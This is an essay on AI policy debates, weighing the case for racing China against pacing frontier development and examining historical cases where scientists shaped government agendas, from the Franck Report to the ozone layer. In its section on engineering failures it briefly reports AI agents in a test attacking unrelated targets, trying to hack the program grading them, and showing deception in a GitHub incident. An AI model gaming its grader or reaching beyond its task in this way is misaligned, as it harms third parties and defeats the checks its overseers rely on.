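The Action Plan opens with the claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", as Asia Times quotes it. The investor Marc Andreessen stated the fear behind this more bluntly in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If AI will give the country that leads its development great economic and military power, it matters a lot which country leads. A country with elections and independent courts seems more likely to use such power responsibly than a one-party state. On this view, the world would be safer with America in first place, even if America developed AI less carefully to get there.

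Amodei accepts most of this argument but wants to use the lead to be more cautious, much as Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes passages in which Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because if they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

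Whether this works depends on how long the lead is. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for the time that American companies use their best models only internally. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, similarly estimated six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, which is more time than a nine-month lead allows unless it grows or China slows down as well.

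America's lead could grow without American AI getting any faster. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects people to find ways around them. If such measures hold, the United States could slow down and still keep a lead. If the lead shrinks anyway, Sacks is right that the United States has little time to spare.

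Many safety measures would harm a country's competitive position much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little, compared with America's advantage in computing power, that it is unclear whether they would hurt or help. This is a good reply to anyone who opposes testing requirements because of China, but it does not apply to a limit on the speed of development, which is meant to have a large effect.

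Using a lead to allow more caution is also politically difficult. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, governments can use "get ahead first" to justify putting off caution forever. An administration that named a figure in advance, say twelve months, would show that it meant to use its lead to be more cautious.

It is also uncertain whether the country that leads in AI would set the rules. Chinese companies let anyone download most of their best models for free, and many people use them, including in the United States. Global standards may follow the most widely used systems instead of the most capable ones. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, it is not obvious that the American government would still control it.

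### The cost of delay

Vance told his Paris audience that AI would have revolutionary uses in health care, job creation and national security. Amodei agrees about the benefits and believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opponent of pacing asks whether anyone would tell a man with advanced cancer that his treatment had broken an international speed limit.

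This is a serious argument, because deaths caused by a delay matter as much as deaths caused by an accident. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that advanced AI will eventually prevent 5 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay leads to 5 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The delay would then save more lives than it loses, on average, if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one-sixteenth of a percentage point.

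Somebody who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that a year of safety work would remove a good part of it, will think that test is easily passed. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, thinks even a 1% risk of an AI takeover is too much to accept to get the benefits sooner. But somebody who thinks extinction is impossible will count only the 5 million deaths. The Irish Times' *You should freak out* (2026) quotes an international scientific report on AI safety, which finds that some experts consider such outcomes plausible and others consider them implausible.

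The calculation also assumes the extra time would be useful. Amodei himself thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes researchers can learn this from today's models. If safety research made little progress during a slowdown, or a less careful country took the lead, the delay would lead to deaths without preventing any.

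The case also depends on how much of the benefit requires fast AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that people could keep using existing systems during a pause in training new ones. New drugs must also go through clinical trials, which often take years. If trials are what limits medical progress, fewer people would die because of slower AI progress than Amodei's hopes suggest, though the number would be higher if better AI could greatly shorten both the search for drugs and the trials.

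The economic loss from a slowdown might come sooner. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. A slowdown that frightened investors would therefore affect people who have nothing to do with AI.

### Rules written too early

Lawmakers who regulate a new technology have to guess which parts of it will matter. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praises Vance for rejecting the "precautionary principle", the idea that regulators should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. R Street, a free-market think tank, prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets companies try things first and has governments deal with problems as they appear.

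The EU's AI Act gives this argument some support, because officials spent much of their effort classifying particular uses of AI just before one kind of system became able to do many of them. But negotiators added rules for general-purpose models late in the process, which shows that lawmakers can correct a bad guess.

The best reply is that waiting is also risky. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If lawmakers start only when a danger is obvious, AI may have changed again by the time they finish. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, says of AI regulation "the sooner the better" in *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), an interview for the magazine of Chatham House, a British think tank.

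A government can also write rules that depend less on guesses about the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law based on five principles. Three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators inside companies. These procedures would still make sense if the main danger turned out to be something nobody had thought of. The other two, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a managed pace for frontier AI generally, depend much more on guesses about the technology. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to say when a company has gone too fast.

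Governments could also prepare rules without yet applying them. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend steps that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated but would make a slowdown possible if it did not. They acknowledge that slowing AI would have real drawbacks.

*ModelTalk* also discusses whether product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product has caused, could replace early regulation. Liability avoids guessing in advance, and the threat of a lawsuit may make a company careful. It works less well for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. Experience with the rules now in force should help settle the wider argument. If regulators keep having to rewrite them, or companies withdraw harmless products, early regulation will look like a mistake.

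### Restraint by one country

The last of the four arguments is that American restraint would achieve nothing, because other countries would build the same systems anyway. The *Dossier* article doubts that an agreement would help, because inspectors could not check what Chinese companies were doing, and concludes that it would slow down "exactly one country". A March 2026 paper from Chatham House is much more sympathetic to international rules but almost as pessimistic about achieving them. It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty, and that China cannot let outsiders see confidential details of its models. It suggests that lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis.

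Supporters of a pause often reply that they want countries to pause together. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the imaginary supporter keeps proposing a mutual, verified pause, while the opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral one. The supporter suggests that each country could monitor the other's data centres, which might be less intrusive than past nuclear inspections. China's weaker position may also give it more reason to accept. If the two governments' new dialogue on AI produced even a small agreement that each could verify, the case for putting competition first would be much weaker.

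Another reply is that American restraint would slow China down too. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy the same training material more cheaply a few months later. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that without drafting China would be 13–14 months behind the US, about twice the present gap. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the American lead might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or on the use of AI in research would reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

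These estimates are rough and rest on little evidence about how much China gains from distillation. The recent defences against distillation are a useful test. If Chinese progress slows noticeably once they take effect, Chinese companies do depend on American ones, and restraint by one country would have some effect. If progress continues as before, Trump's position becomes stronger.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about setting the rules, though people who want the United States to race sometimes make both. If China will have every dangerous system about six months after the United States whatever anyone does, Washington has only about six months to use its lead. A lead long enough to shape the world's rules would also leave some room to slow down.

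### Engineering failures or warning signs

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disputes the danger itself. He regards incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face as engineering failures, not signs of an existential threat. He also thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence. In 2023 he said asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

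A journalist in Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered* takes a similar view of the Hugging Face attack. She says the agents were trying to pass a test, as instructed, and that talk of uncontrolled AI wrongly attributes intentions to a machine.

But researchers who worry about loss of control have long feared this kind of case, in which a system pursues the goal people gave it by means they never wanted. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The gap in the barriers around the test was an engineering failure, but that does not explain why hundreds of agents used it. In August 2026 the British AI Security Institute said that another incident, which affected users of the code-sharing site GitHub, was "the first time we have seen risks around autonomy and deception manifest this clearly" in the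 real world without specific prompting (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

LeCun's view implies that better engineering will make such incidents rarer even as AI systems become more capable. If the incidents continue at companies that have fixed the known faults, or if the systems get better at hiding what they do, he is probably wrong. For now the evidence fits both views, because the incidents are recent and have done little damage.

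Even if he is right that AI safety is an engineering problem, governments may still need to regulate AI. Jet engines became safe partly because regulators would not let airlines use engines that had failed their tests.

### Warnings that protect incumbents

Other critics distrust the people giving the warnings. Vance argued in Paris that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not use it as "cover for entrenching US labs" or for escalating the rivalry with China.

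Regulation could protect the leading AI companies from competition. If a compulsory audit costs $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion pays 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $50 million pays 40%. A common speed limit on AI development could also stop rivals from overtaking the current leaders. The measures against China in Amodei's essay deserve particular suspicion, because cheap Chinese models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stopping distillation might make the world safer, but it would also help Anthropic's business.

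How far a rule protects large companies depends on its details. A law could exempt small developers, and a limit on the pace of development that applied only to the most capable systems would hold back the leaders while others caught up. AI stocks fell after Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown, which is some evidence that the call was not a scheme to increase their profits. The evidence is limited because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so the fall mostly reflects what investors expected to happen to other companies.

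Companies also profit from the case for racing. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that if it restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have since used the same argument to seek government contracts and lighter regulation. A government that ignored everyone with a financial interest would have to ignore much of the case for racing as well as for slowing down.

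Governments can judge a company's sincerity by whether it still supports a law after lawmakers add duties that would cost it money. But a company's motives do not determine whether it is right about the danger. Governments would learn more about the danger from people who can examine the systems and have no stake in what they find.

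## The case that researchers and civil society must set the agenda

Most of the people who can study AI systems without a stake in the result work in universities, independent institutes and civil society. Many of them think it is not enough to answer officials' questions, because officials may never ask the important ones. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments that compete over AI will not raise its dangers unless somebody outside government presses them.
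2. The companies that know most about the dangers gain or lose money depending on what governments believe.
3. Independent experts understand the technology, can look further ahead than politicians, and have colleagues in rival countries.
4. Independent experts should therefore define the problem for governments, and keep proposals ready for the day a government wants one.

The first three steps are empirical, so evidence could refute them. The conclusion also depends on another empirical claim, that experts who try to influence governments sometimes succeed. Finally, it depends on the judgement that unelected people ought to have such influence, which critics dispute.

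*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the milder claim that the geopolitical benefits of AI "may disincline states to adequately regulate AI", and that this pressure may grow as AI improves. It is hard to test whether governments would ever raise AI safety unprompted, because researchers were giving warnings years before any government took much interest. Governments do notice the dangers of a rival's AI. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The argument is more plausible for dangers from a country's own companies, because dealing with those could reduce its lead.

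Companies have a well-established financial interest in the answer, which also makes independent experts harder to find. For example, four of the eleven researchers in Ho and colleagues' group worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and a fifth did contract work for OpenAI. Their proposals may still be sound, but a government that wanted advice from people with no stake would need to consult others as well.

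There is good evidence that some experts look further ahead than politicians. In January 2015, almost eight years before ChatGPT was released, researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss how to make AI safe and beneficial, and more than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed (Belfield, *Activism by the AI Community*, 2020). Experts also have contacts across borders. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) describes a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 at which Western and Chinese scientists discussed "red lines" for AI. It argues that scientists find it easier than political leaders to admit uncertainty, which helps when their governments distrust each other, but warns that scientists can also have political biases.

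### How outsiders get a subject onto the agenda

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whom policymakers consult. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue about such groups, Haas (1992) traced their influence to uncertainty. For example, a minister may hear that a gas in refrigerators could be destroying an invisible layer of the atmosphere. She cannot tell what her country's interests are until she knows what the gas does, so she asks people who study it. They interpret the evidence for her and usually advise her on what to do. If her government hires some of them or sets up a permanent committee, they will keep influencing policy after the first alarm has passed. Their colleagues abroad may be giving other ministers similar advice, so several governments can reach similar conclusions before they start to negotiate.

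Haas did not think that experts could overrule powerful states. He wrote that how far governments follow experts still depends strongly on the distribution of power between countries. One study in his collection looked at the economists who helped plan the international economic order after the Second World War. It found that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl", and AI is no longer such an area.

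*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), a review of research on expert groups, suggests that experts have more influence when an issue is new or complex, when existing policies have disappointed people, and when the experts can reach top decision-makers. They also do better if they try to influence the terms of the debate early rather than the final decision. Experts who want to change policy for reasons other than their expertise risk losing their authority.

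Cross hypothesises that united communities of experts have more influence, because people take experts more seriously when they agree. But they may not have to agree on much. Adler (1992) found in *The emergence of cooperation* that the American arms control experts of the 1960s were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. If AI researchers are similar, those who worry about bias and those who worry about loss of control could still have influence together by agreeing on a specific measure, such as outside testing of new systems.

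In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop separately. He built on earlier work, quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), that described organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". A problem can go unsolved for years because nobody has a workable proposal, and experts can spend years improving a proposal that no politician wants. A policy window opens when the three come together. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the "policy entrepreneurs" who exploit these windows, putting time and energy into connecting their preferred solution to a problem that already has attention.

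Officials' attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) therefore argue that people may need to prepare solutions before policymakers notice the problem, and add that most windows of opportunity close without a major change. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down several hospitals and ministers were eager to act for three months, a group that needed nine months to draft a law on reporting AI incidents would miss its chance, however good its draft.

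A weakness of Kingdon's theory is that it can explain almost any result afterwards. If a campaign fails, its leaders can always say that the policy window was not open. DeLeo and colleagues report the related criticism that researchers who use the theory do not define or measure its main concepts consistently. The theory is more helpful for deciding what to do in quiet years than for predicting when they will end.

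Some groups cannot get their own government to listen. Keck and Sikkink (1998), in *Activists beyond Borders*, studied how such groups find allies abroad. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises their account, known as the boomerang theory. Local activists ask international organisations for help, those organisations win over foreign governments or international bodies, and these put pressure on the activists' government. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes the opposite route, in which international groups that cannot make progress internationally start a campaign through local groups.

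The boomerang strategy of seeking foreign pressure on one's own government would probably work badly against the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI. Both have little to fear from most foreign governments, and either could portray the pressure as an attempt to hold the country back. Pressure on companies looks more promising, because an American company has to follow European law when it serves European customers, even if the US government objects to that law.

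### What Belfield found in 2020

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, applied the idea of an epistemic community to AI. He looked at what the "AI community" had achieved between 2013 and 2019, counting researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers as members. He argued that they had influence because governments needed their knowledge and companies needed their labour.

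Researchers' knowledge helped put autonomous weapons on the international agenda. A campaign to ban these "killer robots", which select and kill targets by themselves, began in early 2013 with the support of many AI researchers. By the end of that year, the states that negotiate limits on conventional weapons had agreed to discuss the subject. But at the end of 2025 there was still no treaty.

AI researchers and technology employees had influence over companies because companies needed their labour. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Also in April, 50 researchers said they would boycott a leading South Korean university over its work with an arms company, and the university soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. Belfield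 observes that managers and officials seem to have thought they could decide on military AI between themselves, when in practice they also needed the employees' agreement.

He used five conditions, condensed from Cross, to judge whether experts are likely to persuade governments:

- The issue is uncertain and politically important.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand what they want.
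- The issue is technical, people trust the data, and the experts' aims are compatible with those of existing institutions.
- The experts get involved early, or in the technical stages of policymaking.
- They have credibility and are more united than their opponents.

Employees are likely to persuade their employers when they are hard to replace, when the company depends on public goodwill, and when they are willing to act together. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. But few AI workers belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements often kept them from speaking out even after they had left.

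Belfield thought that most of these conditions favoured the AI community and would continue to do so. "The window of influence may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close," he wrote. His more specific expectations have proved fairly accurate.

| What Belfield expected or thought possible | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Policymakers would stay interested in what AI researchers had to say | Interest rose sharply in 2023, then fell in Washington in 2025 |
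| The terms of the debate would become more fixed, and AI more political | Both happened, and American officials began to treat "AI safety" as a partisan phrase |
| New capabilities would keep creating new policy problems | Chatbots did so from late 2022, and AI agents have done so since |
| Researchers might become less united | Leading researchers disagree in public about whether AI could cause human extinction |
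| Supporters of military work might become the more united side | Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025 |
| More people would train in AI, but demand might grow just as fast | Companies were still making enormous pay offers to top researchers in 2025 |

Belfield did not foresee how employees would use their power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Belfield was right that AI companies cannot easily defy their staff, but these staff were defending Altman against the board that oversaw him, and many had a financial stake in the company.

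Companies have also become less afraid of protests. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. If AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, companies will need their researchers less, and their threats to leave will matter less. Researchers who hope to use that threat to improve safety may have only a few years to do it.

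### The Franck Report, 1945

Scientists have tried to set the agenda for other dangerous technologies, and the first famous attempt failed. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany, chaired a committee of seven scientists in Chicago who worked on the American atomic bomb. In a report completed on 11 June 1945, they urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They suggested first demonstrating it to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust countries would need to control nuclear weapons together, and that an arms race would follow because other countries could build a bomb within a few years.

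Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Ten days earlier, a committee advising Stimson had recommended that the United States use the bomb without warning. Four prominent scientists advising the committee then reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

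Franck's group did not meet most of the conditions for influence. They made their case after the main recommendation, secrecy kept them from appealing to Congress or the public, and scientists with better access disagreed with them. Perhaps no group could have succeeded, because the war had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans and the government had spent about $2 billion on a weapon that might end it.

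Later events suggest that secrecy and timing did matter. After the war, many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb openly lobbied Congress to put atomic energy under civilian instead of military control, and Congress did so in 1946. However, they were also asking for much less than giving up a surprise attack during a war.

### Pugwash and two arms treaties, 1957 to 1972

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings became regular and let American and Soviet scientists discuss technical problems privately when their governments were barely cooperating.

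One of those problems was how to detect underground nuclear tests. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would record tremors without any foreign staff. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered that December to accept three of them. But the Americans also wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and he would allow no more than three. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, although the scientists' proposal had brought the two sides closer on how to detect them.

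The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has other good explanations. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. Scientists deserve some credit for that worry, because they had measured the fallout and campaigned against the tests.

Their influence is clearer in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. American experts had developed the argument that if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival would build more missiles, and either might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. They spent much of the 1960s explaining this to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere. When American leaders put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, he insisted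 that defence was moral, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

Adler concluded that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared understanding behind this cooperation. There were other good reasons to want an agreement in 1972. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, the Soviet Union was behind in the technology, and both leaders wanted better relations. Cost alone could have made both sides willing to give up defences. But these reasons do less to explain why the two governments came to see defences as a danger in themselves. The experts' success was temporary, because the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

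### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape from a laboratory. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

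The US National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976. Congress considered several bills on the subject the next year and passed none. The episode is the best example of scientists setting an agenda by themselves. Few people outside biology had heard of the danger before Berg's group announced it, and the government adopted the scientists' general approach within 16 months of the meeting.

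A less generous explanation is that biologists regulated themselves to avoid stricter laws, though they may have been worried about accidents too. They also left biological weapons off the programme at Asilomar. Once they had raised the alarm, they could not control who joined the debate. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of this research at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined it.

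The rules were easy to enforce because nearly all the researchers depended on public grants. They did not bind private companies, the first of which, Genentech, was only two months old when the rules took effect.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would rise high into the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978, but there was no worldwide limit. In May 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut CFCs by about half by 1999.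 In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out.

Haas counted this as a case in which experts both framed the issue and identified specific policies. The timing supports him, because governments signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, so they must have been willing to act on expert judgement about a risk.

The main rival explanation is economic. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It could hope to sell substitutes, and a worldwide rule would also bind its foreign competitors. American officials had calculated that the benefits of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost of replacing CFCs, even if other countries did nothing. In the earlier illustration of two states choosing between speed and care, this is a case where L, the expected loss from going fast, is so high that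 each state should be careful whatever the other does.

However, nobody would have counted those skin cancers without the chemists' work. Science gave governments a reason to act, and cheap substitutes made acting easy. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that experts can change what a government thinks its interests are, but weaker evidence that they can persuade one to make a large sacrifice.

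### Who owns AI

These four cases are famous, and people are more likely to remember warnings that worked than warnings that officials ignored. Two or three successes out of four are therefore weak evidence of how often warnings work. AI also differs from all four technologies, mainly because private companies own both the most advanced systems and much of the evidence about them.

In 1974 Berg's group could pause dangerous experiments because they and their colleagues were running them. Academics cannot pause the training of frontier AI this way, because companies do it with computers that universities cannot afford. The nearest equivalent today would be for the senior researchers at several leading companies to all agree to stop at the same time. A government also could not bind those companies through research grants, as the National Institutes of Health bound biologists.

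Private companies made CFCs, as they now make AI systems, but scientists could measure the atmosphere without DuPont's permission. Academics can study an AI system once its developer has released it, but they see little of what it does inside the company before then. Employees can see it, much as Franck's committee could see the bomb project from inside. They can also resign and speak in public, which the committee could hardly have done during the war.

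Ozone scientists could also show that ozone levels were clearly falling. There is no such measure for the risk of losing control of AI, so officials have to rely more on experts' judgement, and those experts disagree. Companies could replace CFCs with gases that did the same job, and governments could still test nuclear weapons underground after the 1963 test ban treaty. Frontier AI has no cheap substitute, because the capabilities that make a system valuable are often the same ones that make it dangerous.

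AI researchers have some advantages over their predecessors. American and Chinese scientists read one another's papers and attend the same conferences, which would have been very difficult for nuclear physicists in 1957. Anyone with an internet connection can also try a recent AI system and form an opinion about it, so researchers do not have to convince the public that the technology exists or matters.

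### What to do while governments are not interested

Whittlestone assumes that political interest in AI safety will rise and fall, and suggests three paths for when it is low. One is to make better arguments, which is close to how Haas thought experts gain influence, but Whittlestone warns that this has limits. Another briefing will not sway an official who already believes in the danger and still puts competition first.

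Her search for policies that also serve a government's other aims avoids that problem, because it takes those aims as fixed. She gives three examples:

- Governments that want economic growth could support the use of AI to develop vaccines, which would also protect people from pathogens that somebody had designed with AI.
- Better monitoring of AI would help officials spot commercial trends and foreign threats as well as dangerous capabilities.
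- Preparation for AI-assisted attacks on power grids or hospitals would protect a government from an expensive crisis, and could help it notice early signs of something worse.

This is the most practical of her suggestions, but it covers some dangers better than others. Defence and health ministries already have reasons to prevent misuse. Popular policies that would also prevent loss of control are harder to find, and a slowdown in AI development would conflict with most governments' plans for growth. If researchers relied only on this approach, they might gradually drop the proposals that no minister wanted, possibly including the most important ones.

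That is a reason to follow Whittlestone's remaining path too, which is to have proposals ready for when interest rises, including blueprints for regulation that has no chance of passing today. This plan applies Kingdon's theory, but uncomfortably, its success may depend on something going wrong. Whittlestone recommends following all three paths at once, and admits that this would be too much for any single organisation.

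A proposal is more useful if experts agree on its technical parts. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the field of AI has many ways to produce evidence and a few to summarise it, but none to establish what scientists agree on. He thinks the international report that Bengio chairs is the best summary available, but that it already takes more than a hundred people many months and should not be given another job. He also argues that the AI summits are too political, as the American speeches at them show. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris wanted governments to address the full range of AI risks, including threats to humanity as a whole, a very different message from Vance's in Paris two years later.

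He would give the job to NeurIPS, a leading annual AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Its scientists reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

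Bommasani suggests starting with cheap experiments at NeurIPS: a working group that meets throughout the year, a special category for papers that try to build consensus, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. The subjects he chose are technical. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them with "state of the art" tools, but researchers have not agreed on what those are. They also disagree about whether computing power is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI used this measure, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. Cross would expect experts to have most influence on questions like these, because politicians rarely have strong views about them and cannot write a workable rule without an answer.

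Experts would find it much harder to agree on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement can lead it to leave out or play down extreme possibilities, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS panel might therefore give governments clear advice about testing methods but say almost nothing about loss of control, and officials could easily mistake that silence for reassurance. To prevent this, the panel would have to state plainly how many experts thought a catastrophe was possible, even if the rest thought the idea was absurd.

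NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, and many attendees work for them. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this as it manages reviewers' conflicts of interest. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to somebody else, whereas a large part of the field has a stake in how strictly governments regulate AI. The surveys could at least report the answers of company employees and academics separately, so that officials could see whether the two groups disagreed.

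Ho and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in 2023, in which governments would jointly set up a Commission on Frontier AI. They expected it to struggle with political interference and a shortage of research on advanced AI. A scientific conference such as NeurIPS would be better protected from government interference, but governments would not have approved its statements, so they could dismiss them more easily than a summary they had agreed line by line.

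## The case against relying on researchers to set the agenda

Even if every researcher at NeurIPS signed the same statement about AI risk, no company would have to change anything. Only a state can force a developer to hand over its test results, send inspectors into a data centre or punish a company that lies. Some critics conclude that advocates of AI safety should focus less on expert agreement and more on political power. Others doubt that experts should lead at all, because of who they are, how they are funded and which issues they leave out.

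### Expertise without political power

Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), argues that advocates of AI safety succeeded in 2023 because they reached politicians first. Rishi Sunak and others knew they needed somebody to explain AI, and the few people who could do it well also offered advice about the risks. Leicht thinks this approach no longer works in the countries that matter most. Politicians now believe they understand AI, often wrongly, and the experts have political reputations. An aide can quickly look up which side somebody took on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

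Leicht describes three things that can make politicians give an issue priority, and thinks AI safety has none of them:

- Lasting public support. Most people say yes when pollsters ask whether they want safety rules, but AI safety hardly appears when people list the issues that matter most to them.
- A party that has adopted the issue. Republicans associate AI safety with the Biden administration, yet Democrats have not campaigned on it, so it attracts hostility from one side without getting protection from the other.
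- A low political price. Congress sometimes passes cheap measures quietly with votes from both parties. Safety rules could slow growth or help China, so either party could score points by attacking them.

He does not expect an accident to win support for AI safety, because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly". Anyone preparing proposals for the next policy window might therefore never get to use them, since the first big accident could be too catastrophic for governments to respond. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that he was too pessimistic, because it was far from catastrophic but still helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown.

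Leicht also warns against two responses to defeat. The first is renaming AI safety "AI security", which will fool nobody if the proposals stay the same. The second is pursuing small victories, such as laws in individual American states. These may do more harm than good, because opponents will blame the whole movement for every clause that goes wrong. He doubts that a law in Texas would affect how the most advanced AI develops. That seems right about Texas but less so about California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

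Some campaigners went further in 2026 and argued that AI safety lacks political will, not research. Researchers already know of many precautions that governments have not required. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check that a customer is not assembling a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended such checks for years, and the White House's 2025 plan for AI supported them, but they were still not compulsory in the United States in mid-2026. Another study of the danger would probably not have changed that. Academics may also be badly placed to persuade ministers, because a minister usually needs to hear the same point from several people she trusts, and academic careers reward saying something new.

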